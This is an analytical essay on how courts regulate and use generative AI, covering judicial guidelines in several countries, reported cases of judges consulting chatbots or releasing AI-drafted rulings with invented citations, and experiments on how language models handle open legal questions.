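In England and Wales, the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Guidance for Judicial Office Holders* (2025) lists legal research and legal analysis as "not recommended" uses of AI. A judge may use AI to remind her of material she would recognize as correct, but it is "a poor way of conducting research" to find new information she cannot verify. The stated reason for advising against legal analysis is that current public chatbots do not reason convincingly. That assessment dates from October 2025 and gets weaker as models improve.

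On August 31, 2026, the heads of Quebec's four courts signed the *Lignes directrices sur l'utilisation de l'intelligence artificielle générative par les juges*, guidelines on judges' use of generative AI. They had felt some urgency after a newspaper found nonexistent cases in a Quebec decision, according to CFJC Today's *Quebec courts say generative AI cannot replace judges' reasoning* (2026). The courts advise against using AI for substantive legal reasoning, analyzing facts, weighing evidence or drafting any part of the reasons for a decision. The courts call the guidelines recommendations, but they also write that AI "must not be used" if its purpose or effect is to determine the legal outcome or formulate the reasons. They object because they consider judging an exclusively human act, so their objection, unlike the English one, would still apply to a model that cited only real cases and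 reasoned as well as an excellent clerk.

In Quebec, the permitted uses of AI depend on whether a selection is descriptive or normative. In a descriptive selection, the tool restates what someone said or wrote, and in what order, so that the judge can check it against the source. Only the judge may make a normative selection, which picks out what is relevant, decisive or credible. Dmitry Shniger, a Toronto lawyer who studies the design of public-sector rules, calls this distinction unworkable in Canadian Lawyer's *Quebec's judicial AI guidelines tell judges only what not to do* (2026). He accepts the ban on legal reasoning but thinks that a tool limited to reproducing what was said cannot do what AI is good at, such as pointing out inconsistencies.

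Rodriguez's curbside voting experiment supports Shniger on the first point, since both summaries were accurate but selected different facts. The Quebec distinction works well for a chronology of events that the judge has already picked, which is one of the permitted uses, but much less well for a summary of a long document.

Some court rules on AI also leave out either clerks or judges. The Quebec guidelines address judges and do not mention clerks. In Canadian Lawyer's 2026 survey, *How Canada's courts are regulating, using, and evaluating generative AI*, only three courts said they had rules for clerks. The California Courts (2025) model policy covers staff for every use of generative AI but covers judges only for tasks outside their adjudicative role, which leaves out deciding cases. It would therefore cover a clerk's research on the scooter question but not the same research by the judge.

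Brazil regulates court AI by type of use. *JudgeGPT* (Ferrari, Narang and Chien, 2025) describes a national scheme, CNJ Resolution 615/2025, that prohibits some uses, such as predicting reoffending from personality traits, and requires safeguards for others it classes as high-risk. Ferrari, a Brazilian federal judge, sat on the working group behind the rules. The Victorian Law Reform Commission's *Appendix C* notes that Brazilian courts build their own generative tools for core judicial work and that the final decision remains the judge's responsibility. *JudgeGPT* also describes a national system in China that finds similar cases, analyzes them and drafts judgments. If earlier courts have split on an open question, a draft built from similar cases would tend to repeat the more common answer.

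### Disclosure and records

English judges have no general duty to describe the research or preparatory work behind a judgment, whether or not they used AI. Dixon and colleagues warn American judges that local rules may require them to disclose AI use. They connect this to the ban on ex parte communication (contact about a case without all the parties present), because a judge who takes analysis from an AI tool may rely on influences that the parties never had a chance to rebut. CEPEJ says any use of generative AI in drafting decisions must be transparent. Paraguay's Supreme Court has adopted a regulation that requires disclosure when AI tools influence judicial processes, according to Digital Watch's *Paraguay introduces AI rules for courts with UNESCO support*.

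In December 2025, UNESCO launched guidelines for the use of AI in courts, which contain 15 principles. Digital Watch's *UNESCO launches AI guidelines for courts and tribunals* (2025) highlights human oversight and auditability, which means that someone can later reconstruct what a system did.

Advice on confidentiality can work against this aim. English judges are advised to turn off the chat history in public chatbots, and Dixon and colleagues leave users to decide whether to keep or delete their prompts. Both are sensible ways to protect private information. But if a clerk asked a tool about an open question and the tool recommended one side, the deleted conversation may have been the only evidence of the recommendation.

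| Text | Permitted tasks | Prohibited or discouraged | Open or novel questions | Verification | Disclosure | Records |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Administrative Office of the United States Courts | Courts may define their own lists | Delegating core functions, including deciding cases | "Extreme caution" on novel questions | Verify all output independently | User considers it | None described |
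| Dixon and colleagues | Research with suitable tools, summaries, timelines, routine orders, editing | Letting AI replace the judge's judgment | No specific advice | A human always verifies | Local rules may require it | User may keep or delete prompts |
| Courts and Tribunals Judiciary (England and Wales) | Summaries, administrative work, reminders of known law | Legal research, legal analysis | No specific advice | Check accuracy before use | No general duty | Turn off history in public chatbots |
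| New York State Unified Court System | Drafts and summaries with approved tools | Decision-making; legal research and writing with general-purpose tools | No specific advice | Review all output; check research independently | No rule in the policy | No rule in the policy |
| Quebec courts | Language corrections, descriptive summaries, chronologies, searches within a given document | Legal reasoning, weighing evidence, drafting reasons | Same as for settled law | Go back to the source | No duty | Optional trace of the judge's own prior analysis |
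| CEPEJ | Overviews of disputed points, case-law suggestions, routine drafting | Replacing the judge's decision or assessment of evidence | Do not entrust novel interpretation to AI | Judge checks summaries against the original | Use in drafting must be transparent | Traceability is a stated aim |

### What checking the output can establish

Every text in the table says the judge or clerk should check what the tool produces. To see how far that instruction goes, suppose a tool's draft in the scooter case says that a scooter is a vehicle because an appeal court in this state held that it is, reasoning that motors endanger pedestrians. A careful clerk would ask several questions about this draft.

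A clerk can use a database to confirm in seconds that a cited case exists, and can check a quotation against the opinion. Reading the opinion will usually settle whether the court decided what the draft attributes to it, though lawyers may legitimately read the case narrowly or broadly. But if another appeal court in the same state has held the opposite and neither ruling is binding, the judge can't look up which one to follow, because nobody with authority over the judge has decided the question.

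If the tool had drafted the opposite paragraph and cited the other appeal court, that draft would pass the same checks. Passing them therefore gives the judge no reason to sign one draft instead of the other.

Suppose that clerks in 100 chambers each ask the same tool which test applies in the Texas case, and that it favors strict scrutiny 55 percent of the time, the invented figure used earlier. Even if every clerk catches every fabricated case and misquotation, about 55 chambers will still start from a draft favoring strict scrutiny and about 45 from a draft favoring the lenient test.

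Checking a draft's citations also does not reveal the rulings it omits. A clerk who looks up each citation in the first scooter draft will not find the second appeal court's ruling, because the draft does not cite it. "Independent" verification could also include researching the question afresh and looking for rulings on the other side. That would reveal the conflict, and it is probably the best reading of the federal advice. But the clerk would then be doing the research that the tool was supposed to save, and the Quebec courts concede that the need for checking can cancel the apparent gains in efficiency.

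Even a clerk who has both rulings can confirm only that the draft's reading is defensible. There is no source where the clerk could look up which ruling is correct, even if Dworkin is right that one of them is.

Under the English test, a judge who uses AI only for material that she would recognize as correct is well protected against fake cases. On an open question, though, she is likely to recognize as correct whatever agrees with her existing view. Dixon and colleagues advise vigilance against this confirmation bias and against anchoring, the influence of a first answer on later judgment. They don't distinguish anchoring from automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it properly. The difference matters for open questions because a clerk who checks every citation has avoided automation bias but may still be anchored to the side that the draft took.

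Verification can help a clerk test a draft's claim that the law is settled, though the rules do not mention this use. If the draft calls a point "well established," a single respectable ruling to the contrary is enough to cast doubt on that. Searching for such a ruling is much easier than checking a choice between two open answers, although finding none proves little.

A judge cannot verify either a clerk's memo or an AI tool's draft on an open question, but the judge can ask the clerk which alternatives she considered and why she rejected them, and will learn over a year which way she tends to lean. A clerk's leanings also affect one judge, while a popular tool can bring the same leaning to hundreds of chambers at once.

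A self-assessment form attached to Quebec's guidelines asks whether the judge did her own analysis before consulting the tool and kept a record of it. This safeguard does not depend on checking the tool's output. A judge who has written down her view of the scooter rule first can see whether the tool changed it. However, the form is optional, and the court system it applies to advises against using AI for legal reasoning. It would be more useful in courts that allow such use.

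### Does any rule ask a tool to show that a point is open?

The English, Quebec, New York and Sedona texts contain no such request, and the Administrative Office's letter describes none. They set out how judges and clerks should behave and rarely specify what vendors' drafting tools must display. Their requirements for the tools themselves mostly concern security, confidentiality and the sources the tools draw on.

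CEPEJ comes closest to addressing unsettled law. It suggests that generative AI could identify the disputed issues by comparing a complaint with the response to it, link each of the defendant's answers to the claim it addresses, and prepare an overview of the points on which the parties agree and disagree. In the Texas case, such an overview would have shown the judge at once that the parties wanted different tests.

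Still, the points the parties dispute don't always match the open questions of law. Lawyers often dispute settled points because their client has nothing better to argue. Both sides can also overlook an open question, especially if neither has a lawyer. If the scooter rider argued only that she had been pushing the scooter with its motor off, an overview of the briefs would list that factual dispute but not the question of what "vehicle" means.

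English advice from the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary lists signs that a party may have used AI, and one of them could lead a judge to overlook an open question. The sign is that the parties cite different bodies of case law on the same issue. This can happen when a chatbot has drawn on foreign law, but it also happens when two lines of authority conflict. A judge should rule out such a conflict before asking whether anyone used a chatbot.

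The legal blog Practice Source paraphrases UNESCO as holding that AI is incompatible with the rule of law if it replaces judicial reasoning or silently steers it. A tool that presents one side of an open question as the only one would be a good example of silent steering. But a judge could not apply this principle without some way to notice the steering.

### A ban on legal analysis, or regulated use?

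The best argument for a ban is that checking has limits. If a draft leads the judge to one of two acceptable answers, the losing party and the appeal court have no error to find. Schlegel, who favors careful use over a ban, told the ABA Journal that when judges make mistakes with AI, "it becomes the law." His point applies even more strongly to an appeal court's choice on an open question, which binds the courts below even though nobody made a mistake.

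Using AI on unsettled law can also be unfair to the parties, who can't answer an argument that a tool gave the judge in private. The Quebec guidelines advise against using AI to obtain outside analysis that could influence a decision unless the parties have had a chance to debate it. That condition suggests an alternative to a ban. If a tool raises a reading that neither side has argued, the judge can ask both to respond to it before ruling.

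Supporters of regulated use start from what judges already do. The Superior Court of Québec's *Artificial Intelligence Pilot Project Summary of Results* (2026) explains that by 2024 several of its judges were using AI tools without oversight, and the court preferred that they use them under supervision. From December 2025 to March 2026, 22 volunteer judges, about 11 percent of the court, tried nine AI agents for tasks such as writing assistance, translation, legislative research and citation, according to the court's *AI Pilot Project Report* (2026). Law Times' *Ontario judges weigh AI's risks and rewards in the courts* reported that 84 percent of participants found AI compatible with the judicial function, though volunteers are more likely than other judges to think so. The pilot also did not test AI on open legal questions, because the court's *Artificial intelligence governance framework*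 ruled out automating legal reasoning as an aim.

Four months after reporting on the pilot, the same court joined the stricter guidelines, partly because none of the four courts had an authorized, secure tool. Judges who used AI privately in 2024 may go on doing so despite the guidelines, and a judge who ignores a recommendation is unlikely to record doing so. A ban is also becoming harder to define because vendors have built AI into the research services that chambers use every day.

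A broad ban would also rule out one of the uses of AI most likely to help with an open question. A clerk who has found only one of the two scooter rulings could ask a research tool for decisions that go the other way, and then read them. This search resembles the check for omitted authority that Dixon and colleagues allow. Quebec's guidelines would discourage it, because they accept searches only within a specific document that the judge supplies.

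The case for banning AI is therefore much stronger for drafting the reasons on an open question than for searching for contrary authority. When the tool drafts reasons, it makes a choice that nobody can verify, whereas a search produces a list of cases that a clerk can look up and read. None of the texts in the table makes that distinction for open questions, although the Sedona list comes close by permitting research and omitting contested reasoning. How much the distinction matters in practice depends partly on whether a draft changes what the judge decides, and most of these texts either assume that it does or do not discuss it.

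## What happened in the cases where judges or their staff used AI?

None of the reported cases contains clear evidence that an AI tool changed a result. In a few, judges asked a chatbot about the meaning of a word or about common knowledge and then published its answers. In others, a clerk or intern used a tool on a draft, and the errors were discovered only after the court released it.

### Is a trampoline landscaping?

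James Snell installed an in-ground trampoline, with a retaining wall around the pit and a decorative wooden cap. When he was sued over a child's injury, his insurer, United Specialty, refused to defend him. His policy covered "landscaping" but did not define it, so he and the insurer argued over whether this job counted.

The Eleventh Circuit (2024), the federal appeals court for Alabama, Florida and Georgia, ruled for the insurer on another ground, so it did not have to define landscaping. Alabama law treats an insurance application as part of the policy, and Snell had stated in his application that he did no work on recreational or playground equipment.

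Kevin Newsom, one of the three judges, joined that opinion and added a concurrence, a separate opinion, about how he had tried to answer the question before the easier ground emerged. He believes that words in legal documents should normally have the meaning that ordinary people give them, but dictionaries did not settle what "landscaping" means. A definition that requires plants excludes walkways and accent lights, and one that requires decoration excludes regrading a yard to keep water out of a basement, which Newsom had done himself and thought of as landscaping. Photographs of Snell's job gave him a feeling, which Hutcheson would have called a hunch, that it was not landscaping, but he couldn't explain the feeling and distrusted it.

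One of Newsom's clerks then asked ChatGPT for the ordinary meaning of "landscaping." The answer covered changes to outdoor space "for aesthetic or practical purposes," including paths, fences and water features. The clerk next asked whether installing an in-ground trampoline is landscaping. ChatGPT's answer began with "Yes" and relied on a single broad definition. Bard, a Google chatbot since replaced by Gemini, gave two definitions in a table. The trampoline counted under the broad one, any change to the visible features of land, but not under the narrow one, planting and maintaining vegetation. Bard's answer ended by calling the question a matter of opinion with no right or wrong answer.

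Bard's answer comes closer than any other in a reported case to a notice that a point is open. It set out two readings and what followed from each. But it offered no evidence that anyone uses the narrow reading, and Dworkin would have rejected its last line. In the main text of his concurrence, Newsom merged the two chatbots' answers, writing that both indicated the job "just might be landscaping." Readers can see how much the answers differed only because he printed both in an appendix.

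The difference could have mattered to Snell. American courts commonly read an ambiguous term in an insurance policy against the insurer that wrote it. Under that rule, Snell might win by showing that "landscaping" has two reasonable meanings, without proving that his is better. A notice that a term is ambiguous can therefore help one side, even if it presents both readings fairly.

### Newsom's case for asking

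Newsom's best argument for consulting language models is that they learn from hundreds of billions of words of online text, from novels and dissertations to comment threads, so their predictions should reflect how people use a word in daily life. They can also use context, for instance to distinguish a baseball bat from the animal. He thought surveying the public would be wildly impractical for a court. Another method, corpus linguistics, measures how people use a word in a large collection of texts, but critics object that it gives too much discretion to whoever picks the texts.

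He also argued that his method is more open than normal practice. Judges who consult dictionaries rarely explain why they chose one definition over another, whereas he published his questions and the full answers.

Newsom considered models' tendency to invent things one of the most serious objections, but he thought it mattered less for questions about a word's general meaning than for questions with one specific answer. He also took seriously the worry that people in poorer communities, who have less internet access, may contribute less to the training text. Lawyers could try different models and wordings until they got the answer they wanted, though he pointed out that they can already do the same with dictionaries.

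One of his tests shows another risk. When he asked ChatGPT for the ordinary meaning of "toboggan," it described only a sled, but in the American South the word can also mean a stocking cap. In a Georgia dispute over a contract for toboggans, that answer would have hidden the question the court had to decide.

Newsom advised judges to try several prompts and several models, and to report all the results. They could also ask a model how confident it is, or repeat a question and count how often the answer changes. He thought judges should ask what a word ordinarily means rather than whether it covers the facts of the case, and he regretted asking directly about the trampoline.

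Following that last piece of advice keeps the model further from the decision, but it can also hide that a question is open. Newsom reported that ChatGPT and Bard gave similar general definitions of landscaping and differed only when he asked about the trampoline.

### Thirty answers about "physically restrained"

Newsom followed much of his own advice a few months later. Rosenbaum (2024) wrote the Eleventh Circuit's opinion in *United States v. Deleon*, which reviewed the sentence of Joseph Deleon, who had pointed a gun at a cashier across a shop counter, taken cash and postage stamps, and left within about a minute. The federal sentencing guidelines increase a robber's recommended sentence if "any person was physically restrained." Nothing in the record indicates that Deleon touched the cashier, but the trial judge applied the increase.

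Earlier Eleventh Circuit panels had held that a robber physically restrains people by leaving them no alternative but to comply. Those rulings bound the panel, so it upheld the sentence. In separate opinions, all three judges wrote that the earlier rulings were wrong, and Rosenbaum noted that federal appeals courts disagree about what counts as physical restraint. Despite that disagreement, every trial judge in the Eleventh Circuit still had to follow the earlier rulings.

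No reputable dictionary that Newsom knew of defined the whole phrase, so he asked ChatGPT for its ordinary meaning. The answer described using physical force or a device, such as handcuffs, to limit someone's movement. He asked Claude, Anthropic's model, the same question twice and was unsettled to get two slightly different answers. He then asked GPT, Claude and Gemini the question ten times each, starting a new chat each time.

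Newsom concluded that the thirty answers shared the idea that physical restraint requires tangible force, through bodily contact or some device. The remaining differences came partly from a model setting that adds randomness. He came to see them as a virtue, because people on the street would also give slightly different answers if asked what the phrase meant.

The answers in Newsom's appendix give some reason to doubt that they differed only in style. At least four of Claude's ten answers listed blocking someone's path as a form of physical restraint, while others left it out. This didn't matter for Deleon, who had not blocked the cashier's way. But Rosenbaum cited cases from other circuits in which robbers had blocked a victim's path or the doors of a bank, and in a case like those, the restraint question could depend on whether blocking counts. The common core was Newsom's own summary,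 and he wrote it with Deleon's facts in mind.

Newsom's experiment did not affect Deleon's sentence. It also shows why ordinary meaning is not enough to answer a legal question. A trial judge in Florida who asked a chatbot what "physically restrained" means and applied the answer to Deleon would have made a legal error, because binding precedent had given the phrase a broader meaning.

### A dog in a hot car

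In *Ross v. United States* (2025), Judges Shanker, Howard and Deahl disagreed about what a court may treat as common knowledge. Niya Ross had left her dog, Cinnamon, in a parked car in Washington, D.C., for about an hour and twenty minutes on a day that reached 98°F, with all four windows open a few inches. A trial judge convicted her of cruelty to animals. Nobody had measured the temperature inside the car, and the animal control officer who examined Cinnamon after firefighters freed her testified that she "looked fine." On appeal, the prosecution argued that everyone knows a dog would suffer in those conditions.

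Deahl agreed and would have upheld the conviction. He asked ChatGPT whether it is harmful to leave a dog in a car for that long, at that temperature, with the windows down a few inches, and got an unqualified yes. For comparison, he also asked about the facts of a 1970 case in which the same court had reversed a conviction for leaving a German shepherd outside for about five hours at roughly 25 degrees. The answer was, in effect, that it depends. Deahl thought the contrast matched both his common sense and the court's earlier decision. His three clerks also asked the hot-car question, and each got an answer that began with "Yes."

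Shanker, writing for the majority, replied with an example from an earlier case, in which the court had held that a jury could not simply assume that a ten-year-old Dodge Intrepid was worth at least $1,000. The majority asked ChatGPT what such a car would have been worth, and it estimated $3,000 to $5,000. If ChatGPT's certainty were a guide to what a jury may assume, that decision would look wrong.

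Deahl then asked whether the Intrepid was worth more than $1,000 "beyond a reasonable doubt," the standard of proof in a criminal trial. The answer changed to "likely," depending on condition and mileage. When he asked about the dog using the same phrase, the answer was still yes.

Both sides had now used the same product to support opposite positions, but neither had asked it the question that divided them. The majority accepted that a dog can die in a hot car but denied that a judge could be sure, without more evidence, that this dog was suffering or would have suffered. Deahl's prompt left out the officer's testimony that Cinnamon looked fine and the shade from a nearby tree, which the majority thought was important and he thought was slight. A prompt that included those facts might have produced a more hesitant answer, and much of the judges' disagreement was about which facts mattered.

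The court reversed the conviction two to one. ChatGPT probably had little influence on either side. Deahl called his use of it a "bit of color commentary" and added that he would have wanted to explore its value and dangers if his opinion had precedential force. The majority doubted that ChatGPT was a good guide to common knowledge. Howard, who joined the majority, wrote separately that both colleagues had used the tool well because neither had delegated the decision to it. He worried more about confidentiality, because a judge could reveal the panel's members by uploading briefs to a public chatbot before the court announced the panel, or leak the ruling by drafting there.

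In 2023 a judge in Cartagena, Colombia, had gone further by asking ChatGPT about the legal issue itself, which was whether a child with autism was exempt from paying fees for therapy. He included the exchange in his ruling for the child. In ruling T-323 of 2024, Colombia's Constitutional Court found no violation of due process, because the judge had consulted ChatGPT after reaching a decision and had not let it replace his own reasoning. The court also called for national guidelines on judges' use of AI. It is sensible to consider whether a judge decided before consulting a chatbot, but outsiders can rarely confirm this, and a judge who asks afterwards may only be looking for agreement.

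### Can a chatbot be evidence of ordinary meaning?

Grimmelmann, Sobel and Stein respond to Newsom's proposal in detail in *Generative Misinterpretation*. They argue that language models are not yet fit for interpreting law in chambers, for two reasons. The first, which they call a reliability gap, is that small changes to the model, its settings or the prompt can change the answer, sometimes enough to change who wins. They compare the published experiments to a consumer survey with one respondent and an interviewer who makes up the questions on the spot.

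Their second reason, the epistemic gap, is that even a repeatable method can measure the wrong thing. If ChatGPT defined "landscaping" the same way a thousand times, that would show that ChatGPT is consistent, but not that people in Alabama use the word that way. Newsom would reply that the training text comes from ordinary people. But companies also train chatbots to give answers that users find helpful, so an answer doesn't simply reflect how people use a word.

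Newsom used free chatbots from 2024, so better models may close much of the reliability gap. On an open question, however, a more consistent model could favor the same side every time, giving judges even less reason to suspect that another answer was available.

Grimmelman and colleagues also object to treating persuasive writing as proof of sound reasoning. People accept judicial opinions partly because they assume that someone worked from the legal sources to the conclusion. A model can write a convincing opinion without doing that work. Because a model can fluently justify either result, its use weakens the protection that Milner sees in writing.

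Another of their targets was *Generative Interpretation*, a 2024 article that proposed using language models to help courts read contracts. Its critics argued that nobody could check whether a model's reading was correct, because legal meaning has no known right answer to compare it with. Arbel and Hoffman, the two law professors who wrote the article, replied in *Generative Gap Filling* (2026) with an experiment in which the right answer was known. They hid a negotiated term in real, signed contracts, such as what should happen after a particular event. They then gave readers the rest of the contract and a situation in which the hidden term would matter, and asked them to predict the term.

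Members of the public got it right about half the time, twice the rate expected by chance. Law students did barely better, practicing lawyers got 59 percent right, and the language models got 88 percent. The models also did well on more than a hundred other contracts of various types. When Arbel and Hoffman rewrote the contracts to favor the other party, the models' predictions changed accordingly, and when they withheld the contract, accuracy fell. The models were therefore using the contract itself, not only general knowledge of contracts.

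This is good evidence that models can find information about a deal that human readers miss. However, the questions had answers because the parties had written the hidden term down. If a city council never thought about electric scooters, there is no hidden clause to recover. Arbel and Hoffman suggest that the method might extend to treaties, patents and perhaps statutes. For contracts, they argue that if a model can recover terms the parties wrote, it can probably also predict terms they would have written, at least where they did not deliberately leave a point unresolved. This inference is reasonable, but the experiment doesn't test it.

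The models were nearly perfect when the hidden term was commercially normal, but only about 60 percent accurate when the parties had chosen something unusual. Although they still beat every group of human readers on the unusual terms, a court that relied on them would make most of its mistakes against parties who had bargained for such terms. The same may be true of open legal questions, because a new or minority reading of the law is by definition less common in the training text.

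Arbel and Hoffman suggest that judges can use models, without letting them decide the case, to check their own overconfidence, extract information from a contract and see a range of possible outcomes. The last use suits open questions best. They would have courts treat a model's prediction as ordinary evidence, which the other side can challenge, and let parties name a model in their contract. In *Snell* and *Ross*, by contrast, the judges published the chatbots' answers with the decisions, when it was too late for the parties to respond.

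### Drafts that courts released by mistake

In the summer of 2025, two federal trial judges withdrew rulings that contained invented material. One of them, Judge Julien Neals of New Jersey, had issued an opinion on June 30 refusing to dismiss a class action by CorMedix shareholders. The shareholders alleged that the company's directors and officers had misled investors while it sought federal approval for a product against catheter-related infections.

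Three weeks later a lawyer for CorMedix wrote to the court about errors in the opinion. Grassley (2025) summarized them as quotations that the defendants denied making, quotations attributed to court decisions that did not contain them, and wrong accounts of how cited cases had ended. Neals withdrew the opinion the next day. ABA Journal's *Federal judge withdraws opinion after lawyer points out fake quotes* reported that the company was not asking him to reconsider the result. In late August he issued a corrected opinion that again refused to dismiss the case, according to Law360's *Grassley Probes Judges' Possible AI Use In Faulty Rulings*.

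The lawyer's letter did not mention AI. The public learned the cause from the press and then from Grassley, the Senate Judiciary Committee chair, who wrote to the judge in October. Neals (2025) replied that a law school intern had used ChatGPT for legal research without permission or disclosure. Chambers policy prohibited this, but the judge had only communicated it verbally. The court then released an early draft by mistake, before the usual review and citation checks.

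The other ruling came from Mississippi, where teachers and others were challenging a state law against diversity programs in public education. On July 20, 2025, the court issued a temporary restraining order, a short-term block early in a case, under Judge Henry Wingate's name. The order referred to parties, allegations and quotations that had nothing to do with the case, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Called Out for Nonfactual Rulings Admit to Use of AI* (2025). It also misquoted state law, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases Judges’ Responses Owning Up to AI Use*. The defendants asked for a correction, and the court replaced the order three days later.

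Wingate (2025) explained that a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, as a "foundational drafting assistant" to compile public information from the case file. As in New Jersey, the court had released an early draft without the normal review. He attributed the mistakes to a failure to confirm information and denied that they reflected errors in the core legal reasoning or the judgment on the merits.

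Wingate may well be right, but his letter does not describe what he had decided before the clerk used Perplexity, or how much of its text he changed. A judge granting this kind of order has to predict, often within days, who is likely to win. A tool that summarizes the allegations helps define the dispute the judge is making that prediction about. Wingate's chambers now requires a second clerk to review every draft and attaches a printout of every cited case. These checks would probably have exposed the invented material, but not a contrary case that the draft left out.

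In Quebec, a newspaper found the nonexistent cases in the decision that later helped to prompt the province's guidelines.

### A neutral memo about a dispute that was over

In *The Tool Followed My Instructions. My Clerk Understood the Assignment*, the Louisiana appeal judge Scott Schlegel describes a failure that involved no invented material. He gave a new legal AI tool, connected to a research database, the file for a writ, which is a request for a higher court to step in outside the ordinary appeal process. He instructed the tool in stages to verify the parties' authorities, do its own research, summarize the record and build a timeline before drafting a bench memo. He also told it not to recommend a result or favor either side.

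Schlegel was impressed by the memo, which was organized, careful and neutral, with no obvious hallucinations. Then his clerk told him she thought the matter was moot, meaning there was no longer a live dispute for the court to resolve, and she was right.

The judge concedes that adding a step to check for mootness might help next time. But he argues that the clerk did not need a better prompt, because experienced clerks ask whether the stated question is the one the court has to answer. This is a single account of one unnamed tool, and human clerks miss threshold issues too. A checklist would also catch many of the common ones. Still, his instructions were about as careful as any that a judge has published. They aimed for neutrality between the parties, and the memo was neutral, but it still assumed that the case was not moot.

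A memo on an open question could fail in the same way. It might give both sides equal space on whether a scooter is a vehicle but never mention that the officer lacked the authority to issue the fine, so the judge would decide a question that did not need an answer.

### Why one-sided drafts stay hidden

The reported cases are a poor sample of how judges use AI, because a case gets reported only if the use comes to light.

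| How the use or error came to light | Where | Could it expose a one-sided draft on an open question? |
|---|---|---|
| The judge published the prompts and answers | *Snell*, *Deleon*, *Ross*, Cartagena | Yes, if the judge chose to publish them |
| A party checked the ruling against its sources | CorMedix, Mississippi | Rarely, since the cases would be real and the quotations accurate |
| A newspaper found nonexistent cases | Quebec | No, for the same reason |
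| A clerk knew the file well | Schlegel's writ | Sometimes, but the public would seldom hear about it |

Suppose judges issue 1,000 rulings with help from AI. Ten contain an invented case, and 100 depend on an open question on which the draft presented only one side. If parties and reporters catch half of the invented cases and none of the one-sided drafts, the public hears about five rulings, all involving fabrication. It would hear about the same five if there were no one-sided drafts, or 300. These numbers are hypothetical, but the point holds for any others. We can't use the reported cases to estimate how common or rare one-sided drafts are.

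Some parties are also more likely than others to catch an error. In both federal cases, a party pointed out the mistakes after a ruling against it. A tenant without a lawyer may not know how to look up a citation, so even fabricated cases are probably easier to miss in courts where many people represent themselves.

Voluntary disclosure is selective in a different way, because judges seem most willing to disclose their use of AI when it doesn't affect the outcome. Newsom published his questions about landscaping and physical restraint in concurrences, and they did not affect either result. Deahl was more comfortable using ChatGPT because he was writing a dissent, which would not become precedent. A judge who let a chatbot settle a close question would have more reason to keep quiet, and many courts have no rule that would require disclosure.

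Some AI use may go unreported because people don't think of it as using AI. Neals distinguishes drafting with generative AI from using ordinary research tools, where he says AI features are now unavoidable. He and Wingate both noted that their citation-checking software includes AI. A clerk might read only the line of cases that a research service ranks first, and the judge could still truthfully report that chambers had not used a chatbot.

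The Administrative Office of the United States Courts told Grassley that it does not systematically track, at the national level, how judges respond to suspected AI use in parties' filings. Its letter also describes no count of AI errors in judges' own rulings.

The corrected rulings don't help much in judging whether AI influenced a decision, because they don't show what the judge would have decided without seeing the first draft. Neals refused to dismiss the CorMedix case in both versions of his opinion. He could have done so because the law clearly favored the shareholders, or because the first draft had fixed his view before he wrote the second.

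## How do language models answer legal questions that have more than one defensible answer?

A reported case shows what a chatbot produced once, whereas researchers running an experiment can give a model the same case file many times, change one detail and see whether the answers change. The models in these experiments date from 2024 and 2025, and more capable ones have since been released, so the exact figures are out of date. The patterns are still useful, partly because some of them grew stronger from one generation of models to the next.

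### A war crimes appeal

Posner and Saran (2026), in *Judge AI*, gave OpenAI's GPT-4o, a leading model of 2024, an appeal that Holger Spamann and Lars Klöhn had already given to judges. Spamann and Klöhn adapted it from the prosecution of Momčilo Perišić, the most senior officer of the Yugoslav army, for helping Bosnian Serb forces that had attacked Muslim civilians. The question was whether a person who supplies an army is guilty of aiding its crimes only if he "specifically directed" his help toward them. The international tribunal's appeal judges required specific direction in a 2004 ruling but not in a 2014 ruling. Between those rulings, the tribunal's trial judges convicted Perišić and its appeal judges reversed the conviction.

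Spamann and Klöhn gave 31 US federal judges an hour with the trial judgment, the briefs, the statute, a statement of agreed facts and one precedent. Half the judges received a precedent that supported upholding the conviction, and the other half one that supported reversing it. Spamann and Klöhn also varied the defendant. Some judges read about a Croat who deeply regretted the violence and later helped lead a reconciliation commission, and others about a Serb who had publicly mocked the tribunal.

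The defendant's character should not have affected the answer, but the judges were about 35 percentage points more likely to uphold the conviction of the unrepentant defendant. The precedent had no reliable effect; if anything, the judges upheld the conviction slightly more often when it favored reversal. None mentioned sympathy in their written reasons. When Spamann and Klöhn repeated the experiment with 91 law students, the students mostly followed the precedent and ignored the defendant's character.

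Thirty-one judges are a small sample, and the two defendants differed in nationality as well as remorse. Posner and Saran add that remorse might be legally relevant if a judge took it as evidence of the defendant's intent.

GPT-4o answered each of the four versions of the case 25 times, and its answers resembled the students' more than the judges'. When the defendant was sympathetic and the precedent supported conviction, GPT-4o upheld the conviction in all 25 runs. About 91 percent of the students upheld it, but only 40 percent of the judges did. Across all versions, the defendant's character made no significant difference to the model's answers.

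GPT-4o did not follow precedent consistently. It upheld the conviction in 98 percent of runs when the precedent supported that result, and in about 76 percent when the precedent supported reversal. Posner and Saran suspect a bias toward upholding trial courts, since most appeals end that way and the model learned from text that reflects this. Similarly, the models Arbel and Hoffman tested on contracts were much less accurate on unusual terms than on normal ones.

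The shift from 98 to 76 percent matters for drafting tools because it came entirely from changing which of two real, conflicting precedents was in the file. In a product that uses retrieval, the search software determines which precedents are in the file before the model writes anything.

The model's reasons were also narrower than a judge might want. They included precedent in 99 percent of runs but never policy, meaning the effect of the ruling on future conduct. Sixteen percent of the judges and 63 percent of the students discussed policy. If Hart was right that judges should settle doubtful cases by asking what a rule is for, the model's reasons left out the most useful part of the analysis.

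### Could a different prompt produce a more realistic judge?

Posner and Saran tried several ways of making GPT-4o behave more like the human judges. Telling it to consider sympathy did not work, and the precedent also stopped affecting its decisions. They then asked it to decide, as a legal realist, the version of the case with the sympathetic defendant and a precedent for conviction. The model upheld the conviction every time and used policy arguments to defend the existing rule. When they asked it to assess the trial court's ruling as a legal scholar instead of a judge, the defendant's character affected its answers, although it never mentioned this in its reasons.

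They also asked GPT-4o to predict how 25 federal judges would vote. It predicted 17 or 18 votes to uphold in all four versions and explained that a minority might be persuaded to reverse. So the model could describe disagreement when the prompt asked about a group, but its estimate barely changed with the law or the facts. A clerk would have been misled by reading "18 of 25" as a measure of how open the question was.

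### Is following precedent a strength?

GPT-4o's answers did not depend on whether the defendant was likeable, which is arguably a strength because courts tell judges to ignore this. Its reasons also matched its ruling in every run, while three of the 31 judges gave reasons for one result and then chose the other. Posner and Saran also cite a study of New York bail decisions, where the law told judges to consider only the risk that a defendant would not return to court. The researchers estimated that a statistical model could have cut jailing by 41.9 percent without any increase in crime. Judges did worse partly because many also considered public safety and the seriousness of the offense.

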